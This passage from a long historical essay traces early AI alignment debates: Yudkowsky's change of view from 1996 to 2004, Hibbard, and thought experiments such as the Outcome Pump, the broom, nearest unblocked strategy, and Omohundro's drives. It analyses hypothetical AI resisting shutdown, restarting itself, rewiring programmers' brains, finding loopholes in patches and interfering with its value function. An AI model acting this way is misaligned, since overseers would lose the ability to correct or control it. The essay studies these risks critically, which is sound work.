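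Hibbard still argued that nearly everyone would give human extinction an extremely low rating, so the AI would not cause it. That follows only if the simulations of people are accurate and the AI uses the simulated ratings as its goal.

The Singularity Institute, whose guidelines Hibbard had attacked nine years earlier, gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference. In the essay *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the paper had since been largely forgotten. He felt vindicated that Stuart Russell, the textbook author, had reached similar ideas in a new book.

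His view of the political danger had hardly changed. In 2003 he worried most about companies and governments building AIs to serve themselves, and the 2012 paper ends by saying that military and economic competition is a greater danger than unintended AI behaviour, the paper's main subject.

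## A first-person account: how Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think the problem hard, 1996 to 2004

Yudkowsky wrote his own account of how he changed his mind, whereas readers have to piece together Hibbard's change from letters and papers. In the autumn of 2008 he published a series of autobiographical essays on Overcoming Bias, eleven of which appear in LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. The essays describe how he went from wanting any superintelligence, as soon as possible, to believing that the one he had planned would have killed everybody. He calls his earlier selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on, and criticizes all of them harshly. He wrote mostly from memory, because he found his old work too painful to reread, but much of that work survives in archives and on mirror sites, so others can check his account against it.

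### Any superintelligence would do

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. On that view there was no alignment problem, and all that mattered was how soon somebody could build the machine. As Yudkowsky recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he defended this with an argument about expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

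1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility can't affect any decision.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. Humans are still arguing about the answer, so we need a superintelligence to find it.
5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, building the machine isn't wrong.

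Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let B and N be the utilities of building and not building the machine if it does. The advantage of building is then

p(B − N) + (1 − p)(0 − 0) = p(B − N)

The second term vanishes, so even someone 99 per cent sure that life was meaningless would have to decide entirely on the basis of the 1 per cent chance that it was not.

In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that the argument works equally well if "meaningless" outcomes have a utility of 100, because only differences in utility affect a choice, and 100 − 100 is also zero. He had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, but a utility of zero doesn't mean "no value", just as 0°C doesn't mean "no heat".

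After this correction, the arithmetic still holds, but the second step covers only the case where every outcome is equally good. There may be no universal meaning for a machine to discover even though people still strongly prefer to stay alive, and that case doesn't cancel out. Yudkowsky had missed this possibility because he assumed that whatever "right" meant, it would compel any mind that understood it.

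Dan Fabulich, who would later object to Finlayson's hard-wired laws, had already found this gap. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, March 1999), he wrote that goals might have value only to the person who holds them. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, it could be correct to call this good while he was correct to call it bad, so he would be right not to support building the AI.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a universal meaning exists, in which case building the machine is worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance that nothing matters to anyone, in which case building it is worth 0. In the remaining 30 per cent, people's goals matter only to them, and the machine takes people apart, an outcome they value at −100. Under Yudkowsky's argument, only the first case counts, so the machine should be built. Across all three cases, the expected utility of building it is 4 + 0 − 30,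 or −26.

The surviving documents mostly support Yudkowsky's memory of this period. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message sent that November, he announced a web page containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity is Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. The argument that the meaningless case drops out also appears in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he says that it "cancels out".

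But in the 1998 text, Yudkowsky also gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence concluding that all goals were worthless, and he expected such a machine to go quiet. So he had considered how his design might fail, but had pictured the failure as harmless. The later essay leaves this out.

Yudkowsky had a second reason to hurry. In a message about the purpose of AI, he wrote that superintelligence would end human history "before it gets ugly", by which he meant wars fought with nanotechnology. He admitted that nobody knew what would come afterwards, but thought it was probably better than waiting for people to blow themselves up. He thought delay was the greater danger, which helps explain why he was ready in November 1999 to build a superintelligence without restraints.

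### A precaution that became a design

As Yudkowsky tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the change began in 2000 with what looked like a minor flaw. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. That would give them a reason to oppose his project, although he thought he had proved that nobody had a justifiable conflict of interest over it. He also felt an obligation to Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to stay alive. He decided to give the AI a backup morality in case it found no universal one.

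Yudkowsky presents this as his own idea, and it may have been, but the essay does not mention that Fabulich had made nearly the same point to him the year before. The objection seems to have had little effect on Yudkowsky's plans until he met it again as a flaw in a theory he wanted to be perfect. In his view, his reasons for taking it up hardly mattered. The important thing was that he now had to work out in detail how to put a morality into a machine, and so got better at thinking about it.

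The result, in June 2001, was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which runs to more than 270 pages.

It starts by ruling out some easy answers. A designer can't rely on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because these tricks stop working as the AI improves. To be safe, the designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the friendly thing even if one of its programmers, or ideally all of them, had got "friendly" wrong.

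His main device for this was a goal system that treated the programmers' statements as evidence about the right goal. Suppose an AI thinks it 80 per cent likely that its proper goal is to make people smile, and 20 per cent likely that it is their wellbeing. It proposes to drug everyone, and a programmer tells it this would be wrong. If the AI gave this objection a 5 per cent chance under the smiles goal and a 95 per cent chance under the wellbeing goal, the probability of "smiles" falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent. An AI with a fixed goal of smiles would learn only that its programmer disapproved, and would have no reason to change its goal.

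This improves on a hard-wired law because the AI has a motive to listen. But someone still has to specify what the programmers' statements are evidence of. An AI that got this wrong could learn the wrong goal even from honest programmers.

Yudkowsky was also more hopeful in this document than in his later work. He mentioned a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. He answered that people use complicated mental machinery to recognise this as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood that machinery might need no compromises in its design. He thought most stories about wishes that backfire were anthropomorphic.

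His plans changed much less than his theory. Yudkowsky recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he described Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. This let him admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, and then 20 per cent, without ever facing one large mistake. Each time, he repaired the argument for the old plan and kept the plan. He gave up on an open-source project to build AI, but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. A note added to his *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) after the institute was founded confirms that the institute had dropped the open-source method.

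### An idea from an unfinished story

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a paper on how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He thought of natural selection, which was blind, as the opposite of intelligence, which could look ahead. A reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that Yudkowsky's AI design stuck rather closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers would find a completely alien mind too hard to build.

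Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he never finished changed his mind. Its plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome. If C was bound to happen, so were B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. This gave him a third example of something that pushes the world towards particular results. He saw that all three were what he called optimisation processes, and wrote that such a process "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

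The new description mattered because the word "goal" had misled him. People easily imagine an agent with a goal wondering whether the goal is a good one, or realising that its programmers meant something else, but they don't expect a physical effect to do either. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model linking actions to outcomes, plus a utility function. He saw that the utility function could be anything, and the machine would steer towards whatever outcome that function ranked highest.

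He then looked again at his 1997 design. He concluded that, to the extent it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably this is because a machine looking for an unknown purpose has reason to collect resources that would serve any purpose. In 1998 he had expected a machine that found no purpose to become inactive.

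Yudkowsky changed his mind without any experiments. The argument shows that his old plan depended on an assumption he had never examined, that a capable mind would care about what is right. It doesn't establish that the AI systems people eventually built would be the kind of optimisers he had in mind.

### What delayed him, and how far to trust the dates

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, blames the delay mostly on status. Other people who hoped to build a general AI respected those who had code, or at least said they were ready to write some, and immediately lost respect for anyone who admitted to not knowing how. He had absorbed that attitude himself. He may also have been reluctant to lose momentum towards something he thought so necessary. Underlying both was a feeling that the future could not really go wrong, which he compares to a teenager's attitude to seat belts.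 He was good at refuting other people's arguments but did not examine his own as severely.

These explanations are plausible, but only Yudkowsky can vouch for them. He wrote the essays to teach readers to reason better, and the moral each one draws may have influenced what he remembered.

Yudkowsky says he isn't sure what order the events came in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He puts the final realisation in late 2002, while the wiki's list of the essays puts it in 2003. One reader quoted a message of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend, and asked whether he had written it before or after the realisation. The answer isn't clear from the message. His counterexamples to Hibbard in May 2003 suggest that the change had happened by then,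 since they describe the kind of failure he had played down in 2001.

### The hard part

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had divided the problem into three. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists them as follows, using "invariant" for whatever target an AI preserves while it rewrites itself:

| Task | His view of its difficulty |
|---|---|
| Keep a well-specified invariant in place as the AI modifies itself | Relatively straightforward in theory |
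| Choose something nice for the AI to do | In between |
| Design a framework for an invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity | "The hard part" |

He illustrated the third task with an AI whose invariant is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them. Such an AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. His other example was the smiley faces from his dispute with Hibbard.

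What the AI should want, the question people most enjoy arguing about, is in the middle of the ranking. Yudkowsky thought a designer's good intentions would make no difference to the outcome until somebody solved the technical problem. He compared debating those intentions to planning the victory party before the revolution.

Most of the document nevertheless deals with the second task. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agreed. The strength of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by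 60 per cent. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky knew that this described an aim, not a method. He pointed out that one could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. He also expected the document to be out of date by late June, and later added that it had become so in two days.

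In seven years he had gone from thinking that the right goal would emerge without deliberate effort to thinking that choosing a good goal was the easier part of the problem. He found the problem harder the longer he worked on it, but this is only one case, and people who thought about the question for as long and stopped worrying had less reason to publish essays about it.

### Legg's objection and Garfinkel's critique

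Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it before building an AI would probably not be first.

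Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendly AI was research on general AI with the unstable designs ruled out. He wrote that "do the right thing" was not a module somebody could add later. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg answered that most AI researchers he spoke to thought safety concerns were nuts. If one of them was going to build a superintelligence anyway, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

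Yudkowsky and Nesov were asking what a safe project would require, while Legg was asking which project would matter. Legg's forecast looks good in hindsight, since MIRI's leaders lost confidence in 2020 that existing research would succeed in time, but that doesn't make it safe to build first and learn along the way.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) questioned how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's forecasts, which by then were extremely pessimistic. He pointed to earlier predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to disaster. In 2001 he guessed that his institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson he expected a small team with little computing power to make the decisive breakthrough,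 whereas recent progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples.

He also noted that in the autobiographical essays Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to worry about AI, but doesn't address his habit of making dramatic and confident predictions. On this reading, Yudkowsky corrected his belief that superintelligence would be good but remained just as confident in his new views.

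Several readers objected. One argued that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that people should adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Others thought it unfair to judge him by predictions he had made at about twenty and since disowned. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference, but he did not accept youth as an excuse, because few people of that age found an organisation and spend years of their careers acting on such a prediction.

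## Thought experiments: why a stated goal, or a goal with patches, can go wrong

The smiley-face dispute dragged on partly because Hibbard and Yudkowsky each thought the other had misdescribed the machine. Other counterexamples leave out nearly all the detail about how the machine works, which makes it easier to see what fails. The best known is in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007).

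A man in a wheelchair can't go into a burning building to fetch his mother, but he owns an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. He can set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If he sets the chance to 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the man shows it a photograph of his mother and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

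This happens because an outcome's weight is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the pump lets it stand. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a firefighter carries her 30 metres away, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Suppose also that the pump lets a future stand one time in a million if she ends up 30 metres away, and every time if she ends up 100 metres away. The rescue then has a weight of 0.05 × 0.000001 = 0.00000005, and the explosion has a weight of 0.00001. The explosion started out 5,000 times less likely than the rescue and ends up 200 times more likely, with no malice or misreading involved.

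The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers strongly away from any future in which the man presses it. But the button is only a proxy for his regret, and a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

He could forbid the pump from blowing up the building, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He also cares about whether she is burned or frightened, and about the family dog and her rescuers' lives. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". He thought people overlook this because a human helper would never consider blowing up the building. Some early biologists made a similar mistake when they predicted that selection for small populations would make animals breed less, whereas laboratory experiments produced cannibalism.

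The conclusion goes slightly further than the story supports. The essay itself makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and a pump too weak to bring about a 1 in 100,000 event could not have made the gas main explode. The story shows that a short description of the result isn't enough for a powerful optimiser, but it doesn't rule out making the optimiser weaker or asking it for less.

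### A small task with no stopping point

Nate Soares (2017) discussed the idea of asking for less in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. His example, presented in a talk at Google, comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom won't stop.

Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Wiener's bottle factory could always raise its score by making another bottle, but the broom's score can never exceed 1. However, the broom maximises its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, its expected score is 0.999. Another bucket might raise that to 0.9995, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The score includes no reward for stopping and no penalty for a wet floor, so the broom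 fetches another bucket.

Mickey could add a penalty for spilled water to the score. If each spilled bucket subtracted 0.01, this flood would end, because the last bucket adds only 0.0005. But the broom would still accept any loss in something he had left out of the score for a tiny gain in something it measures. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's general statement of the problem, which is that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values.

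In Soares's words, people want such a system to "not try too hard", but it isn't obvious how to write that down. A broom told to settle for 99 per cent may still flood the room, because flooding the room also reaches 99 per cent.

The cauldron example shows that giving a machine a modest goal isn't enough to make it behave modestly. Soares still recommended starting with limited tasks instead of trying to solve all of morality first, but he thought researchers had yet to work out how to make a task limited in the sense people intend.

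### Patching the goal

Programmers who see a machine misbehave will naturally add a rule against whatever it did. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference website that Yudkowsky helped found, works through what might happen next. It generously assumes that the AI's utility function really does measure happiness in human brains, that the programmers can see its plans in advance, and that at first they can edit its goal.

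The AI starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official list of controlled drugs, and it starts thinking about how to invent a new one.

The scores below are made up, except for the penalty of 100, which comes from Arbital. Bold marks the plan the AI chooses at each stage.

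| Plan | No penalty | Heroin penalised | Listed drugs penalised | All drugs penalised | AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes and do chores | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| Give people heroin | **95** | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Give people cocaine | 90 | **90** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people a newly invented drug | 88 | 88 | **88** | −12 | −12 |
| Make brains produce their own opiates | Not yet thought of | Not yet thought of | Not yet thought of | Not yet thought of | **99** |

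The first penalty takes 100 points off heroin, but the AI loses only five by switching to cocaine, which scores nearly as well as heroin did before the penalty. A penalty of a million points would have had the same effect. Cocaine is the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most like the blocked one among those the patch doesn't cover.

Once the programmers have penalised every drug, the AI goes back to jokes and chores. They may think they have repaired its goal, but they have only blocked the bad plans it could think of at the time. If Uᵢ is the utility function at stage i and Pᵢ is the new penalty, the next utility function is

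Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The new function still includes the old one, so any plan that scored well before and avoids the penalty still scores well. In Arbital's story, the AI thinks of altering people's brains only after it has become capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

The outcome depends on the numbers chosen, since the AI would never have turned to heroin if jokes and chores had scored 96. The example shows that a patch fails if a similar harmful option remains and the AI finds it, but not how often real systems meet those conditions.

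Arbital says this problem arises only when an AI searches for plans by their consequences, in a world too complicated for anyone to list every plan similar to a bad one, and without an exact definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is almost the centre. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it needs no patches to tell it which final positions are wins. Human behaviour provides some evidence of the problem, because businesses often move to the closest legal practice when a government outlaws a profitable one, though Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for an algorithm.

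In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising something and ruling out a few bad solutions "looks totally doomed", so he doubted that anyone would do it. He expected reasonable people to look for designs that don't maximise an explicit goal, and thought that AI researchers who dismissed the problem might have meant the same thing. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred design, an agent guided by human approval, would turn out to maximise something once somebody spelled out the details. Since both agreed that the quick fix fails, the example can't settle their disagreement about what people will build.

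Patches could also be useful as examples. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when that is forbidden too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat these rules as evidence of a broader rule against breaking vases. More ambitiously, it might learn from "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children.

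One commenter thought this was promising, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the evidence better than any rule about vases. Armstrong later said he no longer really agreed with the post.

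### Two reasons why patches might keep failing

A difficulty is patch-resistant if simple fixes only move it elsewhere. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two usual causes: instrumental convergence and the complexity of what people value.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave the standard argument for instrumental convergence. He explained it with a chess-playing robot in a talk that March, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument goes roughly as follows:

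1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might pay $1 for each move. After three moves he is back where he started and $3 poorer.
3. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. The more of them it removes, the more it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.
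4. For almost any utility function, it helps to stay switched on, keep the function unchanged and acquire resources. A robot that somebody turns off plays no more chess.

In this view, the system treats restrictions as problems to solve. If designers denied the robot access to its own code, or gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it could build another agent to do the forbidden work. "You can try and whack all the moles," Omohundro told the audience, but he thought it hopeless to stop such systems from improving themselves. Arbital applies the same reasoning to shutdown. If a patch stops an AI from deleting its shutdown code, the AI might restart itself after being shut down, or leave another program running to finish its task.

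Omohundro described tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them, and he named some exceptions. For example, an AI might change its utility function to value revenge if this would deter attackers. He had expected listeners to accept the problem and start designing safer systems. But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that although his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic, people had stood up red-faced to object.

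*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises a more serious objection to Omohundro's argument: a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. A program that evaluates only board positions can't rank being unplugged below winning, because being unplugged isn't a position. Omohundro's argument requires a system with a goal about the outside world and a model of that world that includes itself. He touched on this in his talk, saying that a robot whose goal is to raise the number in its internal record of wins can simply change the number, but that a goal about actual games avoids the problem. His argument therefore applies to a capable robot that tries to bring about as many chess games as it can, but not to every chess program.

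Complexity of value is a separate problem, which would remain even if an AI never resisted its programmers. In Arbital's example, the programmers first ask the AI to produce smiles, and it proposes to pin people's lips into place. They ask instead for the brain states that usually cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, so it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce opiates. Finally they ask for events that naturally cause happiness, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world.

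Each new goal is better than the last, but what people value has many parts that don't follow from one another, so fixing the goal for one part doesn't fix it for the rest. A simple word can refer to something complicated. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is simple to say, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. Similarly, "Do this, but not in a bad way" sounds like one instruction because people already know what "bad" covers.

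Early AI researchers also tried patching. They wanted a program to infer a burglary from a ringing alarm, unless there had just been an earthquake. The logic they used required them to keep adding special cases. Researchers later represented the same relationships compactly with networks of probabilities. Arbital uses this history as a warning about patches, but it can also be read optimistically. Endless special cases may mean that researchers are using the wrong tool, and here they found a better one. Arbital says that a problem that resists patching may still be solvable.

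### Moral theories and the golem genie

If ordinary descriptions of happiness are too crude, philosophers might supply a better goal. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested this hope in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with a "golem genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when people must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever.

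Muehlhauser and Helm gave the genie two properties. "Superpower" means that it can reshape the world in ways nobody expects. "Literalness" means that it recognises only precise rules and values, without common sense to fill the gaps. They then considered what a machine with these properties would do under several theories:

- If it had to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible.
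- If it had to minimise suffering, it would probably kill everyone painlessly, since nobody suffers when nobody exists.
- If it had to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want nothing except to lie on the ground. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with one another, so changing them is easier than satisfying them.
- If it had to follow rules, the rules might conflict or leave cases out. Even "never harm a human" gives no answer when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

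The golem genie is a severe test of a moral theory, because moral philosophers don't have to write for a reader with unlimited power and no common sense. Philosophers often use odd cases to find out which principle is true. With the genie, those cases matter in practice, because a powerful optimiser would search for them. But much of the damage comes from the genie's literalness, which Muehlhauser and Helm assumed. They argued by analogy that an advanced machine would also be literal, because evolution gave humans common sense and nothing guarantees that an artificial mind would have it.

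Muehlhauser and Helm also quote Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning that "Our goals themselves are ambiguous". Minsky thought it a tempting mistake to believe that people know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. Even a genie that read minds perfectly might therefore not find a complete list of wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm still recommend work in moral theory, specifically on "ideal preference" theories, which resemble Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what people would want if they knew more.

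Two years later, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed the field's proposals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of fields. The paper accepted that no existing moral theory was fit for a superintelligent machine. It also considered whether giving the machine most human values, or a small core of them, might be enough. But nobody had said clearly what the core would be, and leaving out even one value could be disastrous. For example, an AI without any regard for novelty might fill the solar system with minds repeating one excellent experience forever.

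They added a requirement they thought people often forgot. Making one AI safe is not enough if somebody else can build a dangerous one, so a complete proposal has to make nearly all AIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing much harm. None of the goals and patches described above addresses this requirement.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still found some simple ideas promising. For the medium term, their most promising proposals included regulation, confining the AI, building systems that only answer questions, and giving an AI deliberate weaknesses in its motivation. In 1999 Yudkowsky had dismissed confinement because he thought any superintelligence could talk its way out of a sandbox. Fifteen years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy considered it useful, though not as a permanent solution. For the long term, they preferred machines that learn values and machines with human-like minds.

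### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Readers often find these stories absurd because the machine is brilliant at everything except understanding a simple request. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed this objection at length in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He criticised, among others, a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

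Loosemore saw a contradiction in an AI that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable yet believes that benevolence might require forcing people into something they violently oppose. Most people would call a human who proposed this insane. As a remedy, he suggested "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar check and thought it would be an extremely good idea, but he objected that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine meant to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. He thought Yudkowsky had designed the machine to fail by assuming that efficiency outranked every other consideration.

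Loosemore has a point. Yudkowsky's counterexample works against a machine that treats approval as a score to maximise, but a machine that must get permission before each new kind of action would have to ask about the rewiring. Arbital grants that its happiness story might end well if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users and never deceived them. But somebody would have to build an AI that recognises which plans are new, asks about them honestly and doesn't find a way around the rule.

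Loosemore's broader complaint was that his opponents imagined only one kind of AI, which reasons in logical statements and treats its conclusions as infallible. He knew of no such system with general intelligence. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints act together. He thought the human brain works this way, and so counted the roughly seven billion people then alive as working examples. He expected these designs to take context into account and to notice when a conclusion was ridiculous.

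Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, probably better than they did, but argued that it would use that understanding to serve whatever goal it already had. If the goal was a faulty measure of happiness, the machine could know that its makers regretted the mistake and still have no reason to correct it.

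An obvious fix is to tell the AI to work out what its makers really meant, once it is clever enough, and adopt that as its goal. Bensinger replied that programmers have to write this instruction in code too, while the AI is still too simple to understand "what we really meant". They therefore have to use a rough description instead. If the description is slightly wrong, a more intelligent AI will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. He accepted that programmers might find a way to make an AI care about their true intentions, but said this would amount to solving the problem.

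Loosemore's seven billion examples, human beings, support Bensinger's argument. People understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Soares used this to argue that a process that selects for one goal can produce an intelligent creature with other goals.

Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone guarantees obedience. It is weaker against Loosemore's suggestion that designers could use the AI's understanding, because it assumes that designers have to set the goal before the AI understands much. Large language models, however, first learned a great deal about what people mean from huge amounts of text, and developers then trained them to follow instructions.

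### What language models changed, and what the early texts claimed

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should have made MIRI more optimistic. He separated three things that people often run together:

- An AI may understand human values, in the sense that it can predict what people would approve of.
- People may be able to specify those values, meaning that they have a usable function which tells them how good any outcome is.
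- An AI may care about those values, meaning that it acts to promote them.

Barnett argued that MIRI had treated specifying values and making an AI care about them as two hard problems, and that GPT-4, released that year, had made specifying them look much easier. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. It also tended to do what users intended rather than what they literally said. In principle, a future model's answers could serve as the value function that programmers had been unable to write by hand. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

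In a note added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied the more common accusation, that he or MIRI had once predicted that superintelligences would have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump wasn't an AI and that the essay was about how complicated human values are. That complexity matters, he argued, because it determines how much information someone has to get into an AI's preferences, which is harder than getting the same information into its predictions.

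The older texts support some of what each man says. Years before GPT-4, several of them distinguished what a machine understands from what it wants. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both drew this distinction in their exchanges with Hibbard, in 2006 and 2012. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes says that it is "not sufficient" for a system to be clever enough to work out the intended goals, because its designers must also make it pursue them. Yudkowsky wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that greater cognitive power would not in itself prevent the smiley-face outcome.

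Other passages treat specification itself as a serious difficulty. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that programming an AI to want what people want was hard partly because "it is difficult to specify what we want", and they define their genie as one that takes instructions literally. Arbital predicts that even a set of examples labelled by humans would probably fail to rule out all the strange, bad ways of achieving a goal. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about Hibbard, asks which concept a machine would learn from its examples. In 2017 Soares said the critical work was both to design a process for learning values and to connect the result properly to the part of the system that chooses actions. He considered the connection more neglected.

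The 2007 essay can be read either way. It says that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, which is a point about motivation, but most of it is about how much a wish leaves out. One reviewer of Barnett's article thought it implausible for Yudkowsky to now deny that the story was a parable about AI.

So Yudkowsky is right that the early case did not depend on machines being stupid, and Barnett is right that it included a separate specification problem. MIRI also seems to have been wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match humans at science. Barnett guessed that this was why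 they had thought language comprehension would arrive too late to help.

Their remaining disagreement is about whether a model's judgement would still be reliable if a powerful optimiser used it as a goal. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person does, but badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who asks it about a few hundred plans will probably see no mistakes. An optimiser that scores a billion plans will find about a thousand badly overrated ones, and is likely to choose one of them because it picks the plan with the highest score.

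In his later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky argued that the value function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button or a program on a computer, and that the AI might find it easier to interfere with that than to do what people want. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the judging. He argued that evaluating a plan is generally easier than coming up with one, and that people could use other AI tools, without goals of their own, to help them check.

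## Proofs and formal models: reward signals, off switches and uncertain goals

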